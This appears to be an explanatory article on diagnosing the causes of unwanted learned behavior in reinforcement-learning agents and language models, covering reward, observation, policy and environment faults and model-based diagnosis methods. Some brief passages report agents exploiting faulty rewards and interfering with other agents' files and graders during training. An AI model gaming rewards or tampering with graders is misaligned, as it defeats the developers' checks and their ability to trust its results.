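# Fault diagnosis for unwanted learned behavior: locating the cause in reward, observation, policy or environment

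## The possible sources of unwanted learned behavior

Fault diagnosis means working out which part of a system is defective from how the whole system behaves. Engineers developed its formal methods for machines and circuits whose parts they had designed. The problem is messier in systems that learn. A robot or a chatbot can pick up behavior that nobody intended, and whoever has to correct it must first find out whether it came from the score the system was trained to increase, the information it received, the rule it learned, or the world around it.

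A symptom is an observed difference between what a system did and what people expected it to do. A fault is the defect that produces the symptom. A component is any part that can be faulty by itself and has its own standard of correct behavior. Symptoms and faults do not correspond one to one. Bista (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that unstable training or poor performance after deployment can start in almost any layer of a system, and advises engineers to isolate the layer before changing the learning algorithm.

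### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. The environment is the world or simulator that turns the agent's actions into new states. At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent receives an observation o, which contains some information about that state. The agent then takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state. In training, the agent also receives a reward r, a number it is trained to increase.

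The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. The notation π(a | o) stands for the probability that the policy picks action a on receiving observation o. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training works by adjusting the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. The target is the return, which adds up all later rewards and counts distant ones for less:

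G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because the return looks past the next reward, a sensible action can resemble a mistake. Bista's example is a drone that serves as a flying phone mast. Hovering over a crowd of users earns the most reward now, but the battery is low, and flying off to recharge earns more in the long run. An observer who sees the drone leave the crowd has not yet seen a symptom.

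The agent's observation can also differ from the true state. A robot's camera covers only part of a room, and a network controller's measurements may be out of date. Because the agent acts on its observations, even a flawless policy will act badly when they are wrong. Similarly, motors, software limits and safety filters can change the policy's chosen action before it takes effect. Bista recommends logging both the chosen and the executed action, since otherwise training credits the agent with actions that never happened.

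### Training a language model

A language model enters this loop only after pretraining, in which a neural network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In the notation of the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), pretraining maximizes the sum over the text of log P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of failed training runs, gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions, because quiz questions in its training text usually come in lists.

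The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate good responses to example requests. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model generates its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers. The scorer may be a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. It may also be an automatic grader, such as a program that runs unit tests or compares a final number with the known solution. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for everything after pretraining.

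In the loop, the trained model is the policy, the text it reads is the observation, and the text it writes is the action, which may include commands to a search engine or a computer. Real pipelines have more stages than this outline. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the one behind Olmo 3, an open family of models. A single base model goes through pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts and fine-tuning on worked reasoning before splitting into an instruction-following model and a reasoning model. This branching helps with diagnosis because a habit that both models share may well come from the common stages, while a habit in only one suggests a cause in the training that only that model received.

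A fault in one stage can also show up as a symptom in the next. Verma trained a model to use a search engine and found that the reward stayed flat. The model's search queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check in the same way and training had no better attempt to reinforce. A flat reward looks like a broken grader, but Verma left the reward unchanged and got learning started with a short round of fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples.

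### Causes in training and causes during a run

The reward, the training data and the simulator all shape the parameters an agent learns. The agent's behavior in a given run depends on those parameters and also on its sensors, motors and surroundings during that run. A cause of unwanted behavior can therefore act during training or during the run.

Wrong rewards are the best-known training cause. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* gave an early example in 2016, an agent that prioritized collecting reward signals over other measures of success. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The error can be as small as one constant. One fault that researchers planted for *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so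 an agent does better staying near the small treasures than crossing the grid.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) lists more mundane faults that audits of training runs found in environments for language-model agents. Developers had to fix 24 environments in which agents interfered with each other's files, counters or graders, and 11 with badly designed rewards, such as a reward that grew with the number of tool calls. The most instructive fault is the false zero, which occurs when something breaks on the platform and the environment returns a grade of zero. Training then uses that grade as if it reflected what the agent did. Some behaviors trigger false zeros more often than others, so the zeros push the policy in a particular direction rather than just adding noise. In this way, a fault in the environment produces a wrong reward, which then shapes the behavior the policy learns.

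Correcting the reward function or another cause of such a habit does not change the behavior of an agent that is already deployed. Once training ends, the agent no longer needs the reward or the simulator. It runs on θ, which normally stays fixed until someone trains the agent again. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the language model GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had traced its models' frequent use of goblin metaphors to a reward for a playful personality. GPT-5.5 therefore had the habit too, and OpenAI suppressed it in its coding product with a prompt instruction that users can remove.

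Causes that act during a run leave θ unchanged. A sensor breaks, a motor fails, or the world changes in a way that training did not cover. For a language model, the cause is often in the surrounding software. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes: a lower default reasoning level, a caching bug, and a new instruction to be brief.

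The caching bug was a fault in the observation. Anthropic had meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had chosen its previous steps. The model seemed forgetful to users until a software update fixed the bug.

After identifying the faulty component, an investigator must still determine when the cause acted. Another of the planted faults in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* is a data center temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high. A policy trained with this sensor can learn to allow for the error if the reward reflects the true temperature, but it will then go wrong when a technician fits an accurate sensor. If the policy was instead trained with an accurate sensor,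 it fails when the error appears.

### A robot at the wrong door

Suppose developers train a warehouse robot in simulation to carry parcels to the green door, and by the end of training it does so every time. In the simulator, two doors stand side by side in the far wall, with the green door to the east, nearer the robot's starting point, and the blue door to the west. In the real warehouse, the doors are the other way round. This isn't a fault in itself, because the task is to reach the green door wherever it is. On its first day in the warehouse, the robot takes its parcels to the blue door.

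At least four stories fit:

- The reward paid for any door. The developers forgot to check the color, and the robot learned to go to the nearer door, which in the simulator happened to be green. They need to correct the reward and train the robot again.
- The camera swaps colors. The policy is sound and steers for the door that looks green, which is the blue one. Someone needs to fix the camera, and the robot needs no new training.
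- The policy learned "go east". The reward paid only for the green door, but the green door always stood to the east, so heading east earned full marks. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The developers need to train the robot again with the doors in varied positions, and can leave the reward alone.
- The building differs from the simulator. The warehouse floor slopes down to the east, the simulated floor was level, and steering that should end at the green door carries the robot to the blue one. Either the floor needs leveling or the simulator needs a slope and the robot new training.

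In the sloping floor example, even the location of the fault depends on the reference, which is whatever defines correct behavior for the test. The floor is faulty if the building's specification calls for a level one, but the fault is in the simulator if the robot is supposed to cope with ordinary floors.

A repair that suits one of these faults can fail on another without anyone noticing. Suppose the camera swaps colors, but the developers suspect the policy and retrain it on pictures from the same camera. The robot learns to go to the door that looks blue, which is actually green, and deliveries are correct until somebody replaces the camera. Or suppose the policy learned "go east" and the warehouse manager repaints the doors so that the east door is green. Deliveries are correct again, but the robot still has the fault when it moves to another building. A bigger reward for the green door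 would not fix this policy, because going east already earned the maximum reward in the simulator.

### Detection, isolation and repair

Before any repair, control engineers separate detection, which determines whether there is a fault, from isolation, which determines which component has it. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) expresses the difference with a fault vector f = (f₁, …, fₙ) that has one entry for each possible fault. Detection determines only whether f is zero, while isolation determines whether each entry is zero, which is considerably harder. The robot has four possible faults, and more than one may be present, so there are fifteen possible combinations of faults. Detection distinguishes these from the one healthy case, and isolation has to choose among them. In the formal theory, each combination that is consistent with everything observed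 counts as a diagnosis.

Detecting a fault is easier than locating its cause, but it can still be hard. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The three changes affected different users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. An unrelated display change also suppressed the caching bug in most command-line sessions, and staff missed the bug even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

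Symptoms can mislead fault isolation. *Finding faults* (2021), a review of diagnostics for industrial systems, warns that visible symptoms often include misbehavior that the original fault caused elsewhere. Verma's flat reward was a symptom of this kind. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) adds that isolation must identify what distinguishes two faults even when their symptoms are similar.

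Different faults can produce identical symptoms. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) trained agents to walk from one corner of a five-by-five grid to the opposite corner. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each step gives −0.1, γ is 0.95, and falling into either of two pits ends the attempt. Jueng changed the reward for a pit from −10 to +5, ran the training ten times with different random seeds, and each time got an agent that ended in a pit. The obvious explanation is that the new reward made pits the best choice, and Jueng admits to accepting it at first.

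It was wrong, as Jueng showed by computing the best possible policy exactly, which was possible on such a small grid. The pit is four steps from the start and worth 0.95³ × 5 minus about 0.29 in step penalties, or roughly 4.0. The goal is eight steps away and worth 6.38. The reward therefore still favored the goal, and the agents had explored too little, because the nearby pit kept ending their attempts before they could learn of anything better. When Jueng raised the pit's reward to +20, all ten runs again produced an agent that ended in a pit. This time the reward was badly written: the pit was worth 16.86, so going there was the best policy. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Because the agents end in a pit in both cases, engineers can't tell from the final behavior whether the cause is the reward or too little exploration. They can tell by comparing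 that behavior with a computed optimum, but they seldom have one outside toy problems.

Repair comes last, because a successful repair may not show what caused the fault. Jueng's agents learn the right route when the pits are set back to −10, so restoring that value and retraining would fix both the +5 case and the +20 case. An engineer who tried this first would have a working agent but would not know whether the reward or the exploration had been at fault, or that the same training method may fail again wherever a small payoff lies close to the start.

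## How model-based diagnosis infers faulty components

Model-based diagnosis starts from a description of how each part of a system should behave. An engineer assumes that every part is working, derives what the system should have done, and compares this with what it did. If the two differ, at least one part that the derivation relied on is faulty.

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave the method its standard form. The paper contrasts it with expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program that encoded experienced doctors' rules of thumb. Such a rule might link a symptom to a particular part in 90% of cases. Reiter's method needs only the system's design and its observed behavior, not statistics of this kind. It therefore suits a newly trained agent, which has no history of failures to consult.

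### Components, conflicts and diagnoses

The theory has three inputs. The system description, SD, is a set of logical sentences about how the parts behave and how they connect. COMPONENTS is a finite list of the parts that could be faulty. OBS is the set of observations. The description uses a predicate AB(c), which means "component c is abnormal". For example, it might contain this sentence about an and-gate g, a circuit element that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1:

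if ¬AB(g), then out(g) = in₁(g) AND in₂(g)

The sentence applies only to a working gate and leaves open what a broken one does.

There is a symptom when SD, OBS and the assumption that every component is normal contradict one another. To remove the contradiction, the engineer has to give up some of the normality assumptions. A diagnosis is a set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) for every c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) for every other c}

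is consistent. Blaming every component usually achieves this but is no help to anyone, so Reiter kept only the minimal diagnoses, from which no component can be dropped.

His running example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has two exclusive-or gates, X1 and X2, which output 1 when their inputs differ. It also has two and-gates, A1 and A2, and an or-gate, O1. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it outputs a sum of 1 and a carry of 0.

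Only X1 and X2 affect the sum digit. If both worked, it would be 0 instead of the observed 1, so at least one of them is faulty, which makes {X1, X2} a conflict. If X1, A2 and O1 all worked, the carry digit would be 1 instead of the observed 0, whatever A1 did, so {X1, A2, O1} is also a conflict.

The components in a conflict cannot all be working, so a diagnosis has to include at least one component from every conflict. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Reiter's central theorem is that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. For the adder, these are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

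### The algorithm

Finding a conflict requires a logical proof, which can be expensive, so Reiter's algorithm looks for conflicts only as it needs them. It builds a tree in which each branch adds one component to a list of suspects. At each new point it calls a theorem prover, a program that checks whether all the components not on the list could be working. On the adder it can run as follows:

1. With no suspects, the prover finds a contradiction and returns the conflict {X1, X2}. The tree gets one branch for X1 and one for X2.
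2. On the X1 branch, the prover finds that the other four gates could all be working. If X1 wrongly outputs 0, both digits come out as observed. {X1} is a diagnosis and the branch ends.
3. On the X2 branch, the other four gates cannot all be working, and the prover returns {X1, A2, O1}. Three branches grow from here.
4. The branch with X2 and X1 contains the diagnosis {X1}, so it cannot be minimal. The algorithm closes it without calling the prover.
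5. On the remaining two branches the prover finds no contradiction, which makes {X2, A2} and {X2, O1} diagnoses.

This takes five calls to the prover, while checking every subset of the five gates would take 32. The tree grows one level at a time, so the search finds single faults first, and an engineer who thinks three simultaneous faults are too unlikely to matter can stop after the second level.

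Reiter's published algorithm had a bug that could make it lose a diagnosis, as Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*. The prover may return a conflict that is larger than necessary, and when a smaller one turns up later, the algorithm deletes the extra branches that the larger one created. It can lose a diagnosis if it has already closed one branch because another led to the same set, and then deletes that other branch. The corrected version replaces the tree with a graph in which several paths can lead to the same node, so the node survives as long as one path to it remains.

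### Diagnosing the robot

The warehouse robot that took its parcels to the blue door has four components: the reward R, the observation O, the learner and its policy L, and the environment E. Each needs a standard of correct behavior:

- R is sound if the reward code gives a higher return for delivering to the green door than for anything else the robot could do.
- O is sound if the pictures that reach the policy show the doors in their true colors and positions.
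- L is sound if its policy nearly maximizes the reward it was given, in whatever scene its observations show.
- E is sound if the robot's actions move it as they would on the level floor in the building's specification.

If all four components are sound, the robot ends up at the green door. It went to the blue one, and the prediction depends on all four being sound, so the conflict is {R, O, L, E}. Each component alone is then a minimal diagnosis, which matches the four explanations that fitted the robot's mistake.

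Engineers can shrink the conflict by repeating the delivery and removing one assumption each time. They first bypass the camera and give the policy images they know are accurate. The robot still goes to the blue door. The camera was not used in this run, so {R, L, E} is a conflict. Next they run the policy in a trusted simulator, with accurate images, a level floor and the doors placed as in the warehouse. The simulated robot also goes to the blue door, so {R, L} is a conflict.

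Finally, they run the reward code on both routes. Suppose it gives a reward of 10 for reaching any door, the discount factor is 0.95, and the blue door is 8 steps away and the green one 12. The discounted return is then 0.95⁷ × 10, or 6.98, for the blue door and 0.95¹¹ × 10, or 5.69, for the green one. The higher score for the blue door contradicts the standard for R without relying on any other assumption, so the conflict is {R}.

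| Evidence | New conflict | Minimal diagnoses | Fault combinations still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes to the blue door | {R, O, L, E} | {R}, {O}, {L}, {E} | 15 |
| Same result with the camera bypassed | {R, L, E} | {R}, {L}, {E} | 14 |
| Same result in a trusted simulator | {R, L} | {R}, {L} | 12 |
| Reward code scores the blue door higher | {R} | {R} | 8 |

If the code had scored the green door clearly higher, the last conflict would have been {L}, because a policy that nearly maximized that reward would have gone there.

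The last column shows that the reward is certainly faulty, but that the tests don't rule out a fault in any of the other three components. The blue door is both the nearer one and the eastern one, so the tests don't show whether the policy heads for the nearest door or goes east. If the developers correct the reward and retrain the robot in the old simulator, where the green door is always to the east, it may learn to go east and therefore return to the blue door.

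Strictly, the simulator test gives the conflict {R, L, S}, where S is the simulator. The engineers get {R, L} only by deciding that the "trusted" simulator is sound.

### Which standards are hard to write down

Of the four components, the environment (E) is the easiest to set a standard for, since a building has a specification and a spirit level can check the floor. Software often has a stated design too, which is why the caching bug in Claude Code was plainly a fault. Setting a standard for observations is manageable when somebody knows the true state. It is harder when a sensor sees only part of a room, because incomplete information need not be wrong.

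For R, someone has to state what the developers wanted, independently of the reward code. One sentence is enough for the doors, but describing how playful a chatbot should be would take much more. In practice, the standard there may be a person's judgment of individual answers.

L is the hardest component to check. It is judged against the reward the learner was given, which separates faults in L from faults in the reward, R. If engineers called the learner sound only when the robot reached the green door, every wrong reward would also count as a fault in the learner. But checking whether a policy nearly maximizes a reward requires an estimate of the maximum, which engineers seldom have outside toy problems like Jueng's grid. In that grid, comparing the policy with the computed optimum places the fault in L when the pit's reward was +5 and in R when it was +20. Someone also has to decide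 how close to the maximum a policy must come for L to count as sound.

The standard must also specify where the policy has to do well. A robot that learned "go east" earned the maximum reward in every training run. If the standard covers only the training layout, L is sound, and delivering a parcel to the blue door is consistent with all four components being sound. The only minimal diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that no component is faulty. Goal misgeneralization counts as a fault only if the standard also covers situations outside training.

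The list of components can be incomplete. Reiter acknowledged that his theory cannot handle bridge faults, which are unintended connections between parts of a circuit, because it needs a fixed list of everything that might fail. Suppose the robot has an unlisted safety filter that changes its steering commands. If the filter breaks, the method will attribute the fault to R, O, L or E, since those are the only candidates.

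### Weak and strong fault models

The descriptions of the adder and the robot are weak fault models, because they cover only correct behavior. In *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* (2014), such a model has the form

(¬f₁ ⇒ F₁) ∧ … ∧ (¬fₙ ⇒ Fₙ)

where fᵢ means that component i is faulty and Fᵢ describes how it works when it is not. A strong fault model also describes how each component behaves when it fails.

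*Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) illustrates the difference between weak and strong models with two inverters in a row. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so an input of 0 should come out of the pair as 0. If it comes out as 1, a weak model allows either inverter or both to be faulty. The strong model adds that a faulty inverter can only stick at 0 or copy its input. If both were faulty, the second would have to be copying a 1 from the first, because it outputs 1. But a faulty first inverter with an input of 0 can only output 0, so the strong model rules out a double fault.

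However, strong models make diagnoses harder to summarize. Under a weak model, a broken part may do anything, so adding more faulty components to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis. The minimal diagnoses therefore summarize all the others. Strong models lose this property, as the inverters show. De Kleer and colleagues replace minimal diagnoses with kernel diagnoses, which mark some components as faulty and some as working, and leave open only those whose state makes no difference. There can be exponentially many kernel diagnoses.

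The conclusions drawn from a strong model also depend on how complete its list of faults is. If a camera can fail only by swapping green and blue, one correct picture of the green door proves that it works. The same picture proves much less if the camera can also fail in bright sunlight. To allow for unlisted faults, De Kleer and Williams's program Sherlock gave each component an extra "unknown" fault mode with a very small probability. Nobody has a complete list of the wrong rules a neural network policy could have learned, so L will usually need either a weak model or an "unknown" mode with a high probability.

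### Why a passed test clears nobody

Something went wrong again in all three tests on the robot. Suppose instead that the robot had gone to the green door when the camera was bypassed. Under a weak model, we could infer nothing from this result, because a faulty policy may do anything, including choose correctly this time. Most engineers would still conclude that the camera was at fault.

Poole, in *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis*, traces the difficulty to two meanings of "normal": a component always works, or it produced the right result in the case at hand. Suppose two inverters in series correctly turn a 1 into a 1. Under the first meaning, either could still be faulty. Under the second, they were either both right or both wrong, because a single error would have changed the output. De Kleer and colleagues describe a method by Olivier Raiman, based on what he called the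 alibi principle, that uses the second meaning to clear components.

Engineers need similar extra assumptions to blame the camera after a successful bypass. They might assume that the policy would make the same mistake whenever it faced the same scene, and that no two faults canceled out. The first assumption is reasonable for a policy with fixed parameters and no randomness. The second is false for the robot that developers retrained with a color-swapping camera, because it delivers correctly even though both its camera and its policy are faulty by the standards above.

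### Abductive diagnosis

So far, a diagnosis has only had to be consistent with the observations. In abductive diagnosis, the assumed faults and the background knowledge must together imply what the engineer observed. "The camera is broken" is consistent with the robot going to the blue door, but also with it going anywhere else. If the other components work, "the camera swaps green and blue" implies that the robot goes to the blue door. This diagnosis also identifies what the technician should repair.

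Poole compares consistency-based and abductive diagnosis using batteries that normally supply between 1.2 and 1.6 volts. Two in series measure 1.456 volts, which is too little for two good ones. Consistency-based diagnosis infers that one battery or the other is faulty. Abductive diagnosis requires a description of how batteries fail. If a flat battery gives between 0.3 and 1.2 volts and a shorted one gives zero, a reading of 1.517 volts has three kinds of explanation. Either the first battery is shorted and the second is good, the second is shorted and the first is good, or both are flat and their voltages add up to the reading.

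Engineers can add new faults more easily to an abductive model than to a consistency-based one. Suppose someone might have fitted small batteries that supply 0.5 to 0.8 volts. In the abductive model, the engineer adds one rule for the voltage these batteries produce. In Poole's consistency-based version, the existing rules list every possible cause of a given voltage, so the engineer has to rewrite every rule that covers that range. This advantage matters for learned behavior because people keep discovering new ways for training to go wrong.

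Theseider Dupré's *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited* points out that the two definitions agree when the model predicts one exact value for everything observable. They differ when predictions are vague. In one of the paper's examples, a failing pump reduces the flow into a tank and a control system reduces the flow out. A model that tracks only the direction of each change can't predict how the level will change, so the pump fault is consistent with any later trend but explains none of them. A policy that samples its actions from π(a | o) causes the same problem, because even a complete description of its fault may give the observed action a probability of only 30%.

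### Several faults at once

Reiter judged single faults more likely than multiple ones because components normally fail independently. He still kept double faults such as {X2, A2} as possible diagnoses, which a rule of choosing only the fewest faults would discard.

Multiple faults complicate testing, because a new measurement can create diagnoses as well as eliminate them. One of Reiter's examples has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives 3 and 2. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10. The minimal diagnoses are {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. M2 should output 6 under the single-fault diagnoses and 4 under the double-fault ones. If an engineer measures M2's output and gets 5, all four diagnoses fail, and four new ones replace them, each with three faulty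 components.

If only one component is faulty, each measurement can remove candidates from the list but not add them, so engineers can narrow it down step by step. De Kleer and Williams added probabilities, which let them choose the most informative next measurement.

The assumption that components fail independently is doubtful for a trained agent. A poor simulator can distort both what the agent observes and what it learns, and developers who patch one fault by retraining may create another. A modeler can express such a link in Reiter's logic as AB(c₁) → AB(c₂), but only if they know about it.

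### Diagnosis and actual causality

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality addresses the related problem of identifying which facts in a particular case caused the outcome. A fact is a counterfactual cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. It is an actual cause if changing it together with certain other facts, called a contingency set Γ, would have changed the outcome, but changing only those other facts would not have. A cause's responsibility is 1/(1 + |Γ|), where Γ is the smallest contingency set, so it is 1 for a counterfactual cause and falls as the smallest set needed gets larger.

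Bertossi's *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) connects the two theories by treating consistency as the outcome and the assumptions that each component is normal as the facts that can change. He states that, for weak fault models, a component is a counterfactual cause exactly when it is a diagnosis by itself, and an actual cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal diagnosis, whose other members form its contingency set. In the full adder, X1 therefore has responsibility 1, while X2, A2 and O1 each have 1/2 and A1 has 0. *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015) had already used the connection to find which database entries cause a query to return a given answer.

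A component's responsibility score measures how directly assuming the component is faulty would remove the contradiction, not the probability that it is faulty or its share in the accident. After the robot's first mistake, R, O, L and E all have responsibility 1, even if three of them are working correctly.

The usual definition of actual causality becomes useful once the faults are known. Suppose the policy is rewarded for delivering to any door and the camera also swaps colors. Repairing only the camera changes nothing, because the policy ignores color and goes to the nearest door. Correcting only the reward and retraining with varied door positions and accurate pictures gives a policy that heads for the green door, but the camera's swapped colors still send it to the blue one. The parcels reach the green door only if both repairs are made. Each fault is therefore an actual cause with responsibility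 1/2, but a technician who tests each repair alone will wrongly conclude that neither fault is a cause.

Answering questions like this requires a model of what causes what. Bertossi notes that purely logical sentences don't distinguish causes from effects, and he redraws his circuit as a structural causal model, a network in which an equation determines each variable from its direct causes. His equations also specify what faulty gates do, so the weak fault model becomes a strong one.

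### Faults that did not matter

Standard diagnosis accounts for every deviation from normal behavior, so it can include faults that had nothing to do with the failure under investigation. In *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* (2026), Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues look only for the faults that help explain why a particular requirement failed.

In one of the researchers' examples, a switch controls three lights, and the first two must be on whenever the switch is on. The switch is on, but only the second light is lit. Standard diagnosis correctly reports that the first and third lights are broken, but only the first fault violates the requirement. Their test removes some faults from a diagnosis and checks whether the violation would still follow. Assuming that the third light works would contradict the observation that it is off, so the test may also drop some observations to find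 a similar situation that is consistent.

Bozzano and colleagues tested this method on household circuits and on a power system with three to five generators. It removed irrelevant faults in 24–65% of the standard diagnoses for the household circuits and 76–80% of those for the power system. Preparing the logical formula took up to 21 minutes, but each diagnosis then took at most 0.04 seconds, fast enough to trigger a recovery while the system is running.

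The method assumes that additional faults never make a failing system meet its requirement again. That is plausible for lights and generators, but not for the robot whose policy was retrained to match its color-swapping camera, because those two faults cancel out. If repairing the camera contributed to new failures, the definition would miss this because it considers only faults that are present.

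This method and Reiter's examples treat a system as something that produces one result from one set of inputs. But an agent acts many times, and a fault may come and go. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) extends the theory to systems that change over time. Its hypotheses can record how often each fault occurred and in what order, so a camera that swapped colors once at a junction differs from one that swapped them throughout the trip. A conflict becomes a set of hypotheses, none of which is a possible explanation. Because a fault can recur any number of times, there may be infinitely many hypotheses, and the search is guaranteed to end only under extra conditions.

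## When causes can be told apart, and which test to run next

When several diagnoses fit the same evidence, an engineer needs to know whether any available test can separate them, and which test to run first. Control engineers have worked on separating faults since the 1970s, using numerical predictions where Reiter used logic. They compare each measurement with the value that a model of the healthy system predicts, and call the difference a residual:

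r = y − ŷ

The residual is the difference between the measured value y and the predicted value ŷ, and it stays close to zero while everything works. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky split diagnosis into two stages, generating residuals and deciding what they mean.

### Residuals and redundancy

One source of residuals is a parity relation, a combination of recent measurements and commands that equals zero in any healthy run. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, derive parity relations for systems of the form

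x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), y(k) = Cx(k)

where x(k) is the hidden state at step k, u(k) the command, y(k) the measurement, and A, B and C are known matrices. Take a robot driving in a straight line. Its state is its position, the command is the distance it should cover in the next step, and A, B and C all equal 1. Eliminating the hidden state gives the parity relation

r(k) = y(k) − y(k−1) − u(k−1) = 0

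Suppose each command is for 0.5 meters, and r is the change in measured position minus the commanded distance. If the wheels slip and the robot covers only 0.4 meters, r is −0.1 at every step. If the position sensor starts reading 0.3 meters too far partway through, r jumps to 0.3 once and then returns to zero, because later readings all contain the same error and it cancels in the subtraction. Engineers can therefore tell these two faults apart. But if the sensor has read 0.3 meters too far from the start, r stays at zero, and engineers would need a second source of information about the robot's position to detect the error.

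Every method of this kind depends on such redundancy. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) states that engineers cannot detect or isolate any fault if no part of the model has more equations than unknowns. The remedy is to add sensors.

Another source of residuals is an observer, a model that runs alongside the real system, receives the same commands and keeps correcting its estimate x̂ of the state:

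x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + K(y(k) − Cx̂(k))

The term in parentheses is the residual, and K sets how strongly it corrects the estimate. A single observer is enough to detect a sensor fault, according to *Improved sensor fault detection isolation and mitigation using multiple observers approach* (2017), but isolating the fault usually takes several. Kobayashi and Simon (2004), in *Evaluation of an Enhanced Bank of Kalman Filters*, built such a set for aircraft engine sensors. Each filter is designed for a different fault, and when one occurs, only the filter designed for it keeps estimating accurately. Venkateswaran and Kravaris (2025), in *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation*, also estimate the size of a fault, but their method requires engineers to know the fault's form in advance, such as a sudden step or a steady drift.

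A wrong model can also produce a residual. Chow and colleagues warn that when a modeling error affects the measurements in the same way as a fault, a method that highlights the fault will highlight the error too. They therefore take several plausible versions of the model and choose the parity relations that stay closest to zero across all of them. For a trained agent, the model is often a simulator, so any inaccuracy in the simulator can look like a fault in the agent.

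### The fault signature table

To isolate a fault, engineers test several residuals that depend on different parts of the system. They record the dependencies in a fault signature table, with a row for each test and a column for each fault. An entry is 1 if the fault can affect the test and 0 if it cannot. Each column is a fault's signature, and engineers look for the one that matches the pattern of failed and passed tests. If two faults have the same column, these tests cannot tell them apart, even if repeated.

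Travé-Massuyès and Wotawa (2024), in *Bridging Hardware and Software Diagnosis*, work through a system of two connected water tanks with a pump, a controller and six sensors. Faults in these ten components produce only eight different patterns of failed tests across the four tests used. For example, a fault in the second tank and a fault in the sensor on its outlet valve both cause only that tank's water balance test to fail, so the engineer can't tell from the results which of the two is faulty.

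An additional test separates two faults with the same signature only if it responds to one and not the other. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) gives the signature table of a turbocharged engine with eleven possible faults. With the original seven residuals, three pairs of faults share a column and another fault affects no residual. Four extra residuals make that fault detectable and separate two of the pairs. The two faults in the last pair set off all eleven residuals, so they remain inseparable.

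Matching whole columns treats a passed test as evidence that the components it involves are working. This relies on what Cordier, Dague and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, call the exoneration assumption: a faulty component always makes every test that involves it fail, and faults never cancel out. Reiter's method uses only the failed tests, each of which supplies a conflict.

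The two readings can disagree. Reiter's circuit of multipliers and adders gives an example. When A1's output is wrong and A2's is right, matching columns leaves only A1, M1 or both as suspects. Reiter's method also keeps the double faults {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}, in which one error hides another. Cordier and colleagues propose marking an entry X when a fault may or may not make a test fail, so that passing the test does not clear the component.

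### Four tests for the robot

Four components could have caused the warehouse robot to deliver to the blue door: the reward (R), the learner and its policy (L), the environment (E) and the observation (O). In the table below, 1 means the test still gives a bad result if that component alone is faulty. For the rescoring test, a bad result means the reward code scores the route to the blue door higher than the route to the green one. The costs are invented, but their order is realistic.

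| Test | R | L | E | O | What it separates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the policy the true state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | O from the others | 2 hours |
| Run the policy in a trusted simulator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | R and L from E and O | 8 hours |
| Rescore recorded runs with the reward code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | R from the others | 1 hour |
| Retrain with a corrected reward | X | X | 1 | 1 | R and L from E and O, if the new robot succeeds | 100 hours |

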